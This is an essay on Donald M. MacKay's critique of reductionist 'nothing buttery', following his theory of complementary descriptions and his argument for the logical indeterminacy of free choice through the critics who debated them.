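# Donald M. MacKay's critique of "nothing buttery": whether a mechanistic explanation of a person explains the person away

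## The first statement of the argument, in a 1952 paper on machines and minds

Donald MacCrimmon MacKay (1922–1987) was a British physicist who spent most of his career studying the brain. He took his first degree at St Andrews in 1943, worked on radar for the Admiralty until 1946, and then taught physics at King's College London while writing a doctorate on analogue computing. In his own account, quoted by Haas (1992) in *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay (1922-1987)*, he had designed artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors during the war. When newspapers began to call digital computers "electronic brains", he felt sure that the brain was not a digital computer, doubted that it was an analogue one, and wanted to know what kind of system it was. He published on information theory, the mathematical study of signals and messages, and belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining society of young scientists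 at which Alan Turing also spoke. In 1960 he moved to Keele, where, according to DeLashmutt in *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay*, he helped to establish the Department of Communication and Neuroscience and stayed until he retired in 1982. He was also an evangelical Christian and wrote a good deal of his philosophy for Christian audiences.

MacKay attacked a familiar inference. A woman says she has fallen in love, and a friend who knows some biology tells her it is only hormones. The friend may be right about the hormones, but "only" implies that once we have the chemistry, nothing else is worth saying, for instance about whether she knows the man well or is wise to trust him. Applied to people in general, the inference is that if brain science could account for everything a human body does, a person would be "nothing but" a mechanism, a system that runs entirely by physical cause and effect. MacKay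 later called this "nothing buttery". He thought the physical account might well turn out to be complete, but that the conclusion still would not follow.

MacKay set out the case in *From Mechanism to Mind* (1953), a paper he read on 17 November 1952 to the Victoria Institute, a London society with a long interest in science and Christian belief. Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, finds the idea already in a 1951 article, "Mindlike Behaviour in Artefacts", where MacKay compared people who look for the soul in some organ of the body to a man who looks for triangularity in the separate dots of a triangular pattern. That article was mainly about how to build things. MacKay developed the remark into an argument in the 1952 paper, which the Institute printed with the discussion.

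### How mind came to have no room

MacKay began by tracing a confusion about the mind to the word "causation." People notice that when they decide to move a finger, the finger moves, and that when a rolling stone hits a stationary one, the second stone moves. Because one thing depends regularly on another in both cases, people came to call both causation. But using the same word for both makes the mind seem like a thing that pushes, so it seems reasonable to ask what it pushes with, and where.

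Physiology then gave people two reasons to doubt that the mind moves the body. First, researchers kept finding physical antecedents for bodily movements, and any event simple enough to study seemed to have one. If the chain of physical causes is complete, it leaves no place for a decision to have an effect. Second, it gradually became clear that quite basic features of mental life were correlated with the chemistry and electricity of the body. People had always known that a blow to the head could derange the mind and that drugs could distort a person's character, but this connection went further. Matter increasingly seemed to act on mind, rather than the reverse. This led to the suspicion that mind is a "mere epiphenomenon", a by-product with no effects of its own, and that people are not responsible for anything they do.

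One response is to look for a gap in the chain and put the mind there. Charles Coulson, the theoretical chemist who chaired the meeting, recalled that Descartes had placed the soul in the pineal gland, a position that could last only until anatomists discovered the gland's function. MacKay thought the mistake was to picture the mind as a force, and that more physiology would neither correct this mistake nor make it worse. He probably drew partly on Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who had mocked the "Ghost in the Machine" in 1949. MacKay does not cite Ryle in the paper, but Norman reports ten pages of notes on him, dated January 1952, among MacKay's papers.

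### What the artefacts could do

Most of the paper is about machines, which MacKay called "artefacts". He preferred this neutral word because "machine" had come to mean a servile thing with no purposes of its own, and whether a mechanism could have purposes was one of the questions in dispute.

MacKay's first example is a thermostat. A heater warms a room until the mercury in a thermometer reaches a preset level and pushes open a switch, which cuts off the heat. The room then cools, the mercury falls, and the switch closes again. If someone raises the preset level, the heater comes on and stays on until the mercury reaches the new level. The system behaves as if it were trying to resist changes in temperature, and MacKay was willing to call it "goal-seeking". Its goal is to match the mercury's level to the preset one, and any difference between them triggers activity that reduces it. Engineers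 call the returning signal feedback. The guided missiles of the day pursued their targets on the same principle.

A device of this sort is still deterministic, in that two identical copies with identical information would always do the same thing. MacKay's second example therefore starts with disorder. He imagines a large typewriter with 5,000 keys, each of which prints a whole English word, and a mechanism that strikes the keys at random, producing a jumble. He then biases the mechanism so that the words already on the paper alter the chances of each possible next word. After "eaten my", the names of foods become much more likely than the names of things nobody eats.

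Working out all those weightings by hand would be an enormous task, so MacKay suggested that the machine should learn them. Someone could sit beside it, as with a child, and signal whether its latest string of words made sense. The signals would make successful sequences more probable and unsuccessful ones less so, and the machine would gradually stop producing nonsense. He added that, with enough ordinary English text, the machine might derive its own corrections. If it also received information from outside, what it printed could become relevant as well as meaningful.

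From examples like these, and from the technical papers behind them, MacKay concluded that known physical mechanisms could in principle pass any test for mental attributes that we can specify, because specifying a behavioural test exactly already specifies a mechanism that could pass it. As a claim about machines in general, this is too strong. Turing's work of 1936 showed in effect that no computing machine can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever halt, even though that task can be stated exactly. But nobody has reason to think that human beings can do this either, so the exception is of little use as a test that people pass and machines fail.

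MacKay gave the Scottish verdict of "not proven" on whether such an artefact has a mind. He rejected the joke about a mass of wireless valves falling in love, because a mass of nerve cells does not fall in love either; the person does. A fair comparison would set the personality that the valves mediate beside the personality that the brain mediates. He saw a real difficulty here, more in psychology than in engineering, because we may never understand persons well enough to say what a complete imitation would have to include. He was equally guarded about consciousness. We cannot deduce that something is conscious from the fact that it behaves in every way as if it were, and the same holds for our neighbours. A test strict enough to exclude the artefact might therefore also exclude the person who devised it, as far as anyone else could tell.

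In the discussion, Gordon Barnes thought this left a question open. One could build a series of devices, from MacKay's artefact down through the thermostat to a cork bobbing on water, and would then have to say either that even the cork has a mind or where in the series mind begins. MacKay replied that we can tell a bearded man from a clean-shaven one without knowing which hair makes the beard. That seems right as far as it goes. Barnes had also doubted that anyone who knew the artefact was made of valves and wires would really believe in a person behind it. MacKay answered only by asking why the building materials should be relevant.

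The artefacts matter to the main argument because they undermine the hope of finding something that a machine will never do. If ordinary physical processes can produce the behaviour that people used to credit to a pushing mind, it is unwise to rest human dignity on that search. MacKay called the search "misguided and foredoomed".

### Exhaustive without being exclusive

By this stage of the paper, the mind has no role left at either end. This might seem to support reductionism, the view that a complete lower-level account of a person leaves nothing else true or important to say. MacKay responded by separating two claims that people conflate when they say "nothing but".

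Saying that a person is "nothing but" a mechanism involves two claims. The first is that the lower-level description is exhaustive, meaning that it leaves out nothing observable in its own terms. The second is that it is exclusive, meaning that if it is true, other descriptions are false. Critics of reductionism usually attack the first claim, insisting that the mechanical account must have missed something. MacKay told them to leave that claim unchallenged and ask what supports the second. Usually nothing does. The reductionist shows, or hopes to show, that the physical account is complete, then begs the question by writing "nothing but" as though completeness implied exclusiveness.

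MacKay illustrated the argument with an algebra problem written on a page. A chemist could describe the shape, position and composition of every ink mark and leave out no ingredient on the page. If somebody removed the ink, there would be no problem left. A mathematician could describe the same page in terms of unknowns and equations, and his account would also be complete in its way. The chemist's account has no gap for his to fill. The chemist would still be wrong to say that the page has no algebra on it, or that the problem has no right answer. MacKay said that the two descriptions "do not mix", because "unknown" and "equation" have their meaning within one vocabulary and "ink" and "solvent" within another. He proposed that descriptions of a human action in terms of thought and decision are related in the same way to descriptions in terms of physics. He called such descriptions complementary,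 and said much more about the relation in later years.

The reductionist and the traditional defender of the soul therefore both assume that a complete mechanism would abolish the person, and they disagree about whether the mechanism is complete. This is why MacKay thought it as much a mistake to deny that mind is "nothing but" a by-product of mechanism as to assert it. He wanted people to ask instead whether the mechanical facts, if true, make any difference to a person's responsibilities. In 1952 he gave that question only a couple of paragraphs.

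The page of algebra is a clear counter-example to the general assumption of exclusiveness, which is enough to show that the assumption needs defending. It does not show that minds and brains are another case of the same kind. Physicians once had two accounts of an epileptic fit, one in terms of demons and one in terms of the nervous system. When the neurological account improved, the demonic one was rejected as false, not kept as a complementary description. Someone who thinks that talk of decisions will be abandoned in the same way can accept everything MacKay says about ink.

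### Coulson's mountain and Curling's question

Coulson welcomed the paper warmly but reversed its central terms. He compared accounts of the mind to views of Ben Nevis, which is all rock buttresses from the north and gentle grass from the south. Each view, he said, is exclusive, since photographs of the two faces laid over each other give only a muddle, but none is exhaustive, "as MacKay so properly points out". MacKay had said nearly the opposite, and in his written reply he apologised for not making his usage clear. Coulson used "exclusive" to mean that we should not blend the descriptions, whereas MacKay used it to mean that if one is true the other must be false, and he denied that this held. Coulson took an "exhaustive" description to be one that says everything, whereas MacKay meant one that covers everything there is to observe: "Take the ink away from the page, and nothing is left."

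A view of a mountain from the north is partial, but a climber can fill in the rest with more views of the same kind by walking round it. If the physical account of a person were partial in that way, a reductionist could promise that physics would eventually supply what was missing. MacKay grants that the physical account may already be complete, and still denies that it explains the person away. This is the stronger position, but it leaves him with more to explain, because he can no longer point to anything that the physical account has left out.

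C. D. Curling accepted MacKay's conclusions but asked about the grounds for them. If several descriptions with different logical backgrounds are all admissible, he asked, are they all equally true, and what theory of truth would allow that? Physicists know when to speak of particles and when to speak of waves, but Curling asked whether in other fields it is enough to say, as MacKay had said about personal language, that it "makes more sense" to talk one way than another. MacKay conceded the point completely. He said Curling had found "the real problem in combating reductionism", which was to develop rigorous ways of telling complementary statements from contradictory ones, and that progress would have to be gradual.

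The concession matters because, without such a test, anybody caught in a contradiction can call it complementarity. If a pathologist says that a man died of natural causes and a detective says that somebody poisoned him, they cannot both be right, however different their vocabularies. MacKay warned against letting in "contradictory nonsense" under a respectable name, but in 1952 he had no criterion to offer. He asked instead for a habit of considering whether two accounts of the same thing might both be valid before assuming that one must be rejected.

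### Whether mechanical reasoning can be trusted

The sharpest attack came in writing from H. Martyn Cundy. He first complained that the artefacts proved nothing, since one could get the same result by recording a person's life and playing it back. MacKay answered that a recording cannot hold a conversation, because it would answer a new question with the reply to an old one. Cundy's second argument is harder to answer. He said that if he discovered that another man's apparently rational behaviour had purely mechanical causes, he would at once stop regarding it as reasoning. And if his own reasoning had such causes, he could not trust any of his thoughts, including the thought that his reasoning was mechanically caused.

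He took this from C. S. Lewis's book *Miracles* (1947), where Lewis quoted the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Reppert (2023), in *Haldane vs. Haldane*, gives more of Haldane's 1927 passage. Haldane argued that if moving atoms in his brain settled everything he thought, he would have no grounds for taking any of his beliefs to be true, including the belief that his brain consists of atoms. The beliefs might be "sound chemically", but that would not guarantee good logic. Lewis turned this into a rule that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. We apply something like this rule every day, for example when we discount a man's fear of a dog after learning that a similar dog bit him as a child.

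The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had already challenged the rule in her criticism of Lewis at Oxford in February 1948, which Smilde (2011) discusses in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*. Anscombe pointed out that most natural causes are non-rational, not irrational. An old dog bite gives us grounds to doubt a belief because that kind of cause is known to produce silly beliefs, but having a physical cause is not in itself a reason for doubt. More than four years later, Cundy still wrote "irrational (mechanical) causes" as if the two words were interchangeable.

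MacKay agreed that Reason could hardly be a "product" of mechanical causes, but denied that a mechanical account of the brain would make it one. An algebra problem is not the product of the chalk it is written in, and a computer's conclusions are not the product of the electrical events that make them appear. We can show that a conclusion follows only in the language of logic or mathematics, not in electrical language. Asking whether Reason is mechanical is like asking "whether algebra is chalky, or a mathematical conclusion electrically true".

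This succeeds against the argument as Cundy put it. When someone enters 7 × 8 on a pocket calculator and it shows 56, the circuits fully account for the display, but the answer is still correct, and we check it by arithmetic. So having a complete physical cause does not make an answer unsound. Haldane himself had become a materialist by 1940, when he recalled in "Why I Am a Materialist" that he had once been unable to see what could guarantee that thoughts with physical causes were logical. In 1954, a year after MacKay's reply appeared in print, Haldane withdrew the old argument in "I Repent an Error", on the grounds that computers obey the laws of both physics and logic.

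But the computer is a slightly awkward example. Popper (1977), in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, accepted it as a counter-example, then pointed out that human minds design computers to follow logic and use a great deal of logic in doing so. The chalk example has the same weakness. The last line on the blackboard follows from the first because a mathematician saw that it did and moved the chalk accordingly, but nobody guides the brain in this way. Popper had an imaginary materialist reply that natural selection and schooling have done for brains what engineers do for computers. He then asked what makes a mistake in logic a mistake, since it cannot be that most brains are disposed to avoid it. MacKay could have agreed on that point, because he too held that validity is a matter of logic, not circuitry.

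His reply does not explain why the person comes to hold the belief. Lewis shifted his argument to this question when he rewrote his chapter for a 1960 edition. According to an essay published by Internet Infidels, the new version is that a belief may have both logical grounds and physical causes, but if the physical account is complete, the causes would produce the belief even without the grounds. The grounds would be real but would play no part in producing the belief. Saying that "follows" belongs to another vocabulary does not answer this objection, which is about how descriptions in the two vocabularies come to match.

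MacKay's paper contained material for a better reply to Cundy than the one he gave. The word-printing machine starts at random, and correction makes it favour strings of words that make sense. If different strings had made sense, the corrections and the output would have been different. So whether a string makes sense affects what the machine later prints, without any break in the physics. Something similar might hold for a child who learns to reason. This answer is only partial, because in MacKay's example a human teacher or a body of sensible English supplies the standard. It doesn't explain where the standard for human reasoning as a whole comes from. Anscombe thought Lewis's revision was a real improvement, but she wrote in 1981, in a passage Smilde quotes, that there was still no answer to the question of what connects the grounds of a belief with its actual occurrence.

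## The name "nothing buttery" and the theory of complementary descriptions, 1954 to 1974

When Curling asked how to tell complementary descriptions from contradictory ones, MacKay admitted that he had no rigorous method. He kept returning to the problem for the next twenty years. He also found better examples than ink on a page, and he named the mistake he was attacking "nothing buttery."

### Lamp 57

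In July 1954 MacKay gave a talk in Oxford called "Man as Observer-Predictor", published the following year. Norman quotes its central example, an electric sign that displays an advertisement by switching many small lamps on and off. If someone asks why lamp 57 is out, the answer is electrical, perhaps a broken filament or a loose wire. But if the advertisement is untrue, "it is no good accusing the electrician of incompetence". MacKay's rule was that the terms of a question determine the language in which we should look for the answer.

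Suppose the sign reads OPEN SUNDAY but the shop is shut on Sundays. An electrician could list every lamp, its circuit and the times it lights, and a second electrician could use the list to build an identical sign. We discover the mistake by reading the words and comparing them with the shop's hours. The electrician still has nothing to add to his list, because it was already complete without the statement that the advertisement is false.

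The two accounts are not independent, however. MacKay said that something must be true in one language for something to be true in the other, and we can take this further than he did. If lamp 57 lights the upper right stroke of an 8, its failure turns a price of £8 into £6. A customer who asks why the price is wrong should then be told that a lamp has failed, so MacKay's rule is too simple. We need the shop's price list to know that £6 is an error, but the cause of the error is electrical. MacKay allowed for something similar in people in 1960, when he wrote that a brain tumour might lie behind a man's hallucinations and that a surgeon might end them by removing it. He thought that when nothing has gone wrong in the brain, we should discuss decisions as decisions.

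### How the mistake got its name

The term "nothing-buttery" was in print by 1960. MacKay (1960) used it in a heading in *Man as a Mechanism*, a talk that the journal *Faith and Thought* printed from a recording, and explained it with two examples. In the first, a sailor signals to the shore with a lamp. A scientist could record the wavelength and timing of the flashes completely enough to reproduce exactly what a man on shore saw. The man on shore learns that the ship is in trouble by reading the same flashes, without detecting anything the scientist had not measured.

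In the second example, two mathematicians are arguing about a figure they have drawn on a blackboard. A visitor who knows no geometry cannot understand the excitement, since to the visitor there is "nothing there but chalk". MacKay used the name "nothing buttery" for the idea that, because there is only chalk on the board at one level, it is superfluous or senseless to talk about what is there in any other terms. The same light reaches everyone's eyes, and with some teaching the visitor could learn to see the angles too, without needing a sixth sense.

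In *Donald MacKay and Semi-materialism*, a letter defending MacKay's views, Barclay (1991) credits him with coining "nothing buttery". MacKay's own wording in 1960, "what I like to call", supports this and suggests that he had been saying it for some time. In 1961 the biologist Peter Medawar used the word with a different meaning in *The Phenomenon of Man*, his review of the book of that name by the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He listed nothing-buttery among the symptoms of bogus writing, mocking sentences such as the one calling man "nothing else than evolution become conscious of itself", in which Teilhard was making people sound grander rather than explaining them away. Medawar neither explained the word nor mentioned MacKay, so he may have picked it up in conversation or invented it independently. The word was at least fourteen years old when MacKay published *The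 Clockwork Image* (1974), his book on science from a Christian point of view.

### Embodiment instead of cause

MacKay argued that the chalk does not cause the geometry problem, because a cause and its effect are two events, whereas drawing a triangle in chalk is only one. He said instead that the chalk "embodies" the figure. Nobody can change the figure without changing the chalk, but someone could draw the same figure in ink or sand. He called this "a relation of necessity but not a relation of causality", and proposed that brain activity embodies thought in a similar way, though he did not think the human case was as simple.

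Some of the evidence MacKay cited seems to suggest that brain events cause experiences. Surgeons operating on conscious patients under local anaesthetic had found that a current applied to one part of the brain would move a patient's hand, and the patient would say that the hand had moved itself. A current applied elsewhere could make a patient say "I'm thirsty", as though the thirst were his own. On MacKay's view, the current caused a change in the patient's brain, and the thirst was that same change as the patient experienced it, not a second event that the brain then produced. Similarly, if I jog a mathematician's arm, I make the chalk land somewhere else and so change the figure, but the chalk does not then have to act on the figure.

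MacKay thought people went wrong by treating embodiment as causation, as in the joke about the girl who says "It ain't my fault, it's my glands". She talks as though her glands were another person who had pushed her.

In 1960 MacKay described the dependence as running both ways, so that given either the bodily or the mental activity, you have the other. This can't be quite right, since a lamp can flash at random without carrying a message. MacKay (1974) was more careful in *"Complementarity" in Scientific and Theological Thinking*, where he noted that if a letter disappears from a line of print, the ink must have changed, but many particles of ink can disappear without changing any letter. He had already remarked in 1951 that the relation was not symmetrical.

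William Dembski later called MacKay a "semi-materialist" because of this one-way dependence. He identified it as supervenience, meaning that nothing can differ at a higher level unless something differs at a lower one. Barclay replied that MacKay's view was the opposite, because MacKay allowed physical changes that make no difference to the mind. But supervenience allows those too, so Dembski was right to use the term. He was wrong to infer that the soul must therefore derive from the body, just as it would be wrong to infer that geometry derives from chalk because the position of the chalk determines which figure is on the board.

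### Alexander: different features or the same ones?

The philosopher Peter Alexander objected in *Mind* in 1956 that MacKay was using one word for two relations. According to Norman, Alexander called two descriptions "alternative" if they deal with the same features of a situation, so that one translates the other. A temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit is an example, and in theory we could manage with either. He called descriptions "complementary" if each deals with features that the other cannot, as with the weight and colour of an apple. Alexander thought MacKay needed alternative descriptions to say that science and religion describe the very same data, which was how he avoided leaving gaps in science, but needed complementary ones to say that we cannot do without either. Alexander thought it would be simpler to admit that science cannot deal with everything.

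MacKay replied in 1957 that a situation is a pattern of events, not a collection of features to be divided between descriptions, and that two descriptions may each cover every event while bringing out different aspects of the pattern. He compared them to projections of a solid figure. If we project a house straight down onto a horizontal plane, every point has a place on the plan, but the plan does not show heights. A projection onto a vertical plane shows the heights but loses something else.

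Norman regards Alexander's objection as a misunderstanding, and says that Alexander's alternative would send us back to looking for God in the gaps of science. I don't think the objection is so easy to dismiss. The plan of a house lacks information, since nobody can work out the height of the roof from it. If a physical account of a person is like the plan, it leaves out some fact about the person, which is roughly what Alexander was saying. The signal lamp is a better example for MacKay's purposes, because anyone who has a full record of the flashes and knows Morse code can work out the message.

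MacKay separated these cases in 1974. Two views of a building are at the same logical level. An engineer's account of the currents in a computer and a mathematician's account of the equation it is solving are at different levels, and he called their relation "hierarchic". He also made clear that calling such accounts exhaustive was a limited claim, since they "are not exhaustive of what can be said about the subject". This brings him closer to Alexander, because both now accept that physics does not cover every truth about a person. MacKay still denied that the missing truths are about some additional event or ingredient, and his argument against nothing buttery depends only on that denial.

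### Bedau: has MacKay borrowed the word from physics?

Hugo Bedau objected mainly to MacKay's vocabulary. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had introduced the term "complementarity" into physics in the 1920s to deal with experiments in which light behaves sometimes like a wave and sometimes like a stream of particles. In *Complementarity and the Relation Between Science and Religion* (1974), Bedau argued that the term gets its meaning from Bohr, so people who apply it to religion should mean something closely analogous. He suspected that MacKay did not. Bohr's complementary descriptions come in pairs, like complementary colours, but MacKay allowed any number of them.

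In his reply, published alongside Bedau's paper, MacKay pointed out that Bohr had taken over an existing word and that the *Oxford English Dictionary* allows it to relate more than two things. He then argued that Bohr's case was one instance of a wider logical relation, and used sound to show why. A note must last for some time to have a definite frequency, and an infinitely short click has no definite frequency at all. If Δν is the imprecision in the frequency and Δt the imprecision in the time, then on a standard definition of imprecision

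Δν × Δt ≥ 1/4π.

This is pure mathematics and would hold whatever the laws of physics were. Physics comes in with the experimental finding that a particle's energy is proportional to the frequency of the associated wave, E = hν, where h is Planck's constant. Multiplying both sides by h gives

ΔE × Δt ≥ h/4π,

so the more exactly we specify the energy of an event, the less exactly we can say when it happened. MacKay took the general point to be that two descriptions are complementary when the conditions for using the terms of one exactly rule out the conditions for using the terms of the other exactly.

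This seems to me a good answer to Bedau's complaint about the word. It also means that the success of quantum mechanics is no evidence that mind and brain, or God and nature, are complementary. MacKay accepted this, and warned theologians against relying on "dubious analogies with current physical theory".

### Can the test convict anyone?

MacKay agreed that calling two statements complementary is empty unless we can say what would make them not complementary. MacKay (1968), in *What Makes a Contradiction?*, had approached this through geometry. Suppose two points, P and Q, have the same coordinates (x, y). If both lie in one plane, they cannot be in different places. But if there is a third dimension, one may be directly above the other. A radar operator sees this whenever two aircraft meet on his flat screen and do not collide. MacKay concluded that when experience supports both sides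 of an apparent contradiction, there must be a dimension we have overlooked.

The obvious worry is that anyone accused of contradicting himself can claim another dimension. MacKay's 1968 essay makes this defense easier, because it makes every proof of contradiction depend on an assumption about how many dimensions there are and requires the accuser to prove it. MacKay did say that experience must support both statements, and that people working within agreed assumptions can still catch one another in contradictions. But someone who is confident of both his beliefs will usually think that experience supports them.

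In the 1974 paper, MacKay gives a better test. Two accounts in different categories are incompatible if the correlate of one, in the categories of the other, is contrary to what the other affirms. For example, if a watcher on the shore reports that a ship signalled SOS by lamp, there should have been three short flashes, three long and three short. If a recording shows that the lamp was dark all night, the watcher is wrong, and he can't defend his report by saying that he was speaking the language of messages. The test also shows why the detective and the pathologist who disagree about a man's death cannot both be right, because a poisoning requires a poison to have acted on the body, and the pathologist's finding excludes that. MacKay adds that anyone who claims that two accounts are complementary has to say how their standpoints differ.

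So the test can show that someone is wrong, but only if we know what a higher-level claim implies at the lower level. This is often unclear in the cases that matter most, and the test cannot settle it. "She decided to leave" may imply that nothing in her brain had already settled the matter, in which case a deterministic neuroscience would contradict it. But it may imply only that her brain was working as brains do when people decide things, and then there is no conflict.

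### The extension to God

In the 1960 talk MacKay added a further level for religion, suggesting that spiritual life is embodied in a person's psychology much as psychology is embodied in the brain. A psychologist might then explain how somebody came to be converted without showing that God had nothing to do with it. MacKay did not mean that any way of changing people would count as conversion. Surgery might make an angry man peaceable, but MacKay compared this to getting rid of a geometry problem by rubbing out the lines, which does not help a mathematician who wants to solve it.

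By 1974 MacKay was applying his theory of complementary descriptions to prayer. A sceptic may say that an event was not an answer to prayer because its causes were already at work before anyone prayed. MacKay replied that the praying belongs to the same pattern of causes, and that the believer attributes the whole pattern to God. He compared God to a novelist, who creates the whole story rather than just interfering now and then. Rios (2011) reports that the best-known evangelical scientists of the later twentieth century used complementarity to avoid reductionism while keeping both science and theology.

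MacKay would not use complementarity to reconcile the Resurrection with the view that every event in history obeys scientific law, because he believed that the Resurrection was an alternative to what would have happened in the ordinary course of nature. He also would not let theologians use complementarity to treat the life of Christ as a story with a moral and stop asking whether it happened. The moral of a fable does not describe the events in the fable, so it cannot be a complementary description of them.

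One of MacKay's own examples shows the weakness of extending the argument to religion. If I think I am hearing a message in Morse code and then find that it is a fly buzzing, I have made a mistake, not discovered a complementary aspect of the fly. He therefore held that experience has to show whether a higher-level reading is valid. With geometry this is easy, because the visitor can take lessons and will end up agreeing with the mathematicians. With other people, we have treated them as conscious all our lives, and it works. Religious experience has not produced that sort of agreement. The argument gives believers a reason not to fear a complete science, but it gives atheists no reason to think that the religious reading is valid.

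### Who reads the brain?

The advertisement, the signal and the chalk figure are doubtful models for a person because their meaning depends on someone looking at them. Suppose the lamps in a shop window spell GIFT. An English reader expects a present, but in German the word means poison. The lamps are the same for both readers, so what they mean depends partly on who reads them. If nobody could read, the lamps would no longer advertise anything.

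A woman alone on an island can decide to build a raft without anyone inspecting her brain and interpreting its activity as a decision. If brain activity had to be interpreted before it could be a thought, the interpreter's brain activity would need an interpreter too, and so on without end.

MacKay had the beginnings of an answer. He said in 1960 that a person making a decision describes the same unity as the brain scientist does, but "from the inside rather than from the outside", so the woman herself supplies the second standpoint. He also told a questioner that a computer handles only the tokens of beliefs, and that persons, not their brains, believe things. But nothing in the chalk example corresponds to this inside view, because only the mathematicians, not the blackboard, are aware of the geometry.

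In a 1962 article, which Norman summarises, MacKay asked when we may apply mental words to something. He required that it behave in the right ways, and that we be able and willing to deal with it as someone we can talk to, not just as an object to examine. These are sensible conditions for deciding whether to call somebody else conscious, but they don't explain what makes the woman on the island conscious when nobody is there to talk to her. MacKay had said in 1960 that there was "no perfect analogy" for being a person, and what makes her conscious is a large part of what his analogies leave out.

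## Whether a complete account of the brain would abolish choice, 1957 to 1978

A critic can accept everything MacKay said about lamps and chalk and still believe that a complete brain science would abolish choice. Suppose a woman spends a week deciding whether to leave her job. The critic agrees that "she is weighing it up" and "her nerve cells are firing in this pattern" describe the same events. But if her brain is deterministic, a scientist who knew every detail of it on Monday could calculate that she will resign on Friday. The critic concludes that the scientist already knows the truth about her decision, and that it seems open to her only because she knows less. Pointing out that the two descriptions are complementary doesn't answer this objection, because the critic accepts that she decides but denies that anything is left for her to settle.

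MacKay called his answer "logical indeterminacy". He argued that even if brains were fully deterministic, no complete prediction of a choice would have an unconditional claim to the chooser's belief. A prediction has such a claim if she would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it. He developed this argument in "Brain and Will" (1957), "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960) and his Eddington Memorial Lecture of 1967, "Freedom of Action in a Mechanistic Universe". He granted determinism for the sake of argument, without claiming to know whether it was true of brains, to show that it would not abolish choice.

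### A description that changes its reader

The idea came from a puzzle that MacKay put to the Ratio Club in about 1952. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, quotes his account. MacKay imagined an instrument that would let people inspect any part of their own brains. Someone who looked at her visual system would disturb it by looking. She could avoid this by having the instrument report in words, but the problem would return if she turned it on the part of her brain that stores her beliefs. As Norman explains, if she believed the report, it would have to state that she believed that she believed that she believed, and so on.

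In his 1960 talk, MacKay imagined a "super-scientist" who writes a description of a man's brain for him to read. If the description is about the man's metabolism, he can believe it without changing his metabolism. If it is about his breathing, the excitement of reading may change the rate, but the scientist can allow for that. Suppose the man normally breathes 14 times a minute, and reading a figure x makes him breathe 8 + x/2 times a minute. If the scientist writes 14, the man will breathe 15 times, so the scientist should write 16, which will make him breathe 16 times.

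MacKay argued that when a man reads a scientist's description of his brain, the description changes the state of the part that takes it in, and that the scientist cannot allow for this change in advance. The man would therefore be wrong to believe the description, and the scientist would know this. MacKay took "the truth" to be something that anyone would be right to believe, so he refused to call the description the truth about the man. The man would be right to believe that he has a decision to make, and that it won't be made unless he makes it.

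MacKay did not put the argument in symbols, but a reconstruction is short. Let P be a description of an agent's brain, and let F(P) be the state of her brain after she has come to believe P. For P to be fit for her to believe,

P must describe F(P).

MacKay's strong claim is that no such P exists if P covers the part of the brain that stores beliefs, because her brain would already have to be in the state that the description was going to produce. This reasoning is unconvincing because P only has to be right once she believes it. The figure 16 was wrong about the man's breathing until he read it. Similarly, a note that reads "you now believe that you are holding a note" correctly describes anyone who believes it. A brain may well lack the room to store a complete description of itself, but that would not rule out a short prediction such as "you will resign".

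MacKay also made a weaker claim, which is easier to defend. Suppose the scientist does find a P that describes F(P). The agent would then be right to believe P, but she would not be wrong to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would put her brain into a different state and make P false. Norman explains why with a condensed version of the argument. A complete list of a woman's beliefs has to include whether she believes the list. If the entry is that she does not, she cannot correctly believe the list. If the entry is that she does, the list is correct only if she believes it. Either way, no one can tell her that the list is right whatever she thinks of it.

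### Porridge or prunes

The weaker claim holds for complete descriptions of what someone believes, but the critic was worried about a prediction of what someone will do, which is much less than a complete description. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay tried to cover such predictions too. We call a sneeze involuntary because, once it is far enough advanced, we can do nothing about it even if an observer tells us it is coming. But if an observer tells us that we are about to choose porridge rather than prunes, we can go along with him or defy him. If he tries to allow for the effect of telling us, he must also allow for the effect of that allowance, and so on without end. MacKay credited the basic point to the philosopher Karl Popper, who had discussed the limits of predicting machines in 1950.

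The breathing example showed that the endless regress is not inevitable. With only two dishes to choose from, we can list every way a person's belief about her breakfast might affect what she eats.

| If she believes she will have porridge | If she believes she will have prunes | Sort of chooser |
|---|---|---|
| she eats prunes | she eats porridge | contrary |
| she eats porridge | she eats prunes | suggestible |
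| she eats porridge | she eats porridge | set on porridge |
| she eats prunes | she eats prunes | set on prunes |

The strong claim is true only of the contrary chooser, who falsifies either prediction by believing it. C. W. Hume raised a similar case after the 1960 talk. In it, a scientist calculates that a man will choose prunes "out of cussedness" if told he will choose porridge. The scientist tells him "porridge", privately predicts "prunes", and is right. MacKay replied that the man ought not to believe what the scientist tells him, since it is false, and that the private prediction would no longer be valid if the scientist told him that instead. Both points are correct, but the scientist still knew what the man would choose.

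The suggestible chooser fits the weaker claim. Either prediction will come true if she believes it, so neither binds her.

The woman who is set on porridge is a problem for MacKay. She would be right to believe the prediction "porridge" and wrong to disbelieve it, so it passes his test for an unconditional claim, which puts her breakfast in the same class as the sneeze. Yet she may be choosing porridge simply because she likes it. Coghill gives his own example of a hotel breakfast at which he would certainly have the full English without beans. If an observer told him so beforehand, he would believe it and be right.

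MacKay could answer that people like this have already made up their minds, so they have no choice left for anyone to predict. That would mean that a father who will get up for his crying baby tonight, whatever anyone tells him, isn't choosing to when the time comes. But we usually give people credit for being reliable in this way, and so did MacKay, who wrote in 1954, in a passage Norman quotes, that "the more physically reliable my brain is, the less excuse I have".

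MacKay's test deals better with another old objection. In a published discussion, someone compared his view to that of a falling stone which, if it could think, would believe it was falling of its own free will. MacKay answered that the outside evidence shows only that his bodily processes are determined, not that he is. He could have answered more simply that if an observer told the stone when it would hit the ground, it would hit the ground then whether or not it believed him.

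### Why MacKay did not want help from quantum chance

Many defenders of free will in MacKay's day looked to quantum physics, in which nobody can predict exactly what a single electron will do. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had suggested that such events might occasionally add up enough to affect a decision. MacKay called this kind of defence "misguided and immoral". He thought it was misguided because it made responsibility depend on a gap in the physics of the brain when logical indeterminacy was enough, and immoral because it would excuse people from choices that were really theirs.

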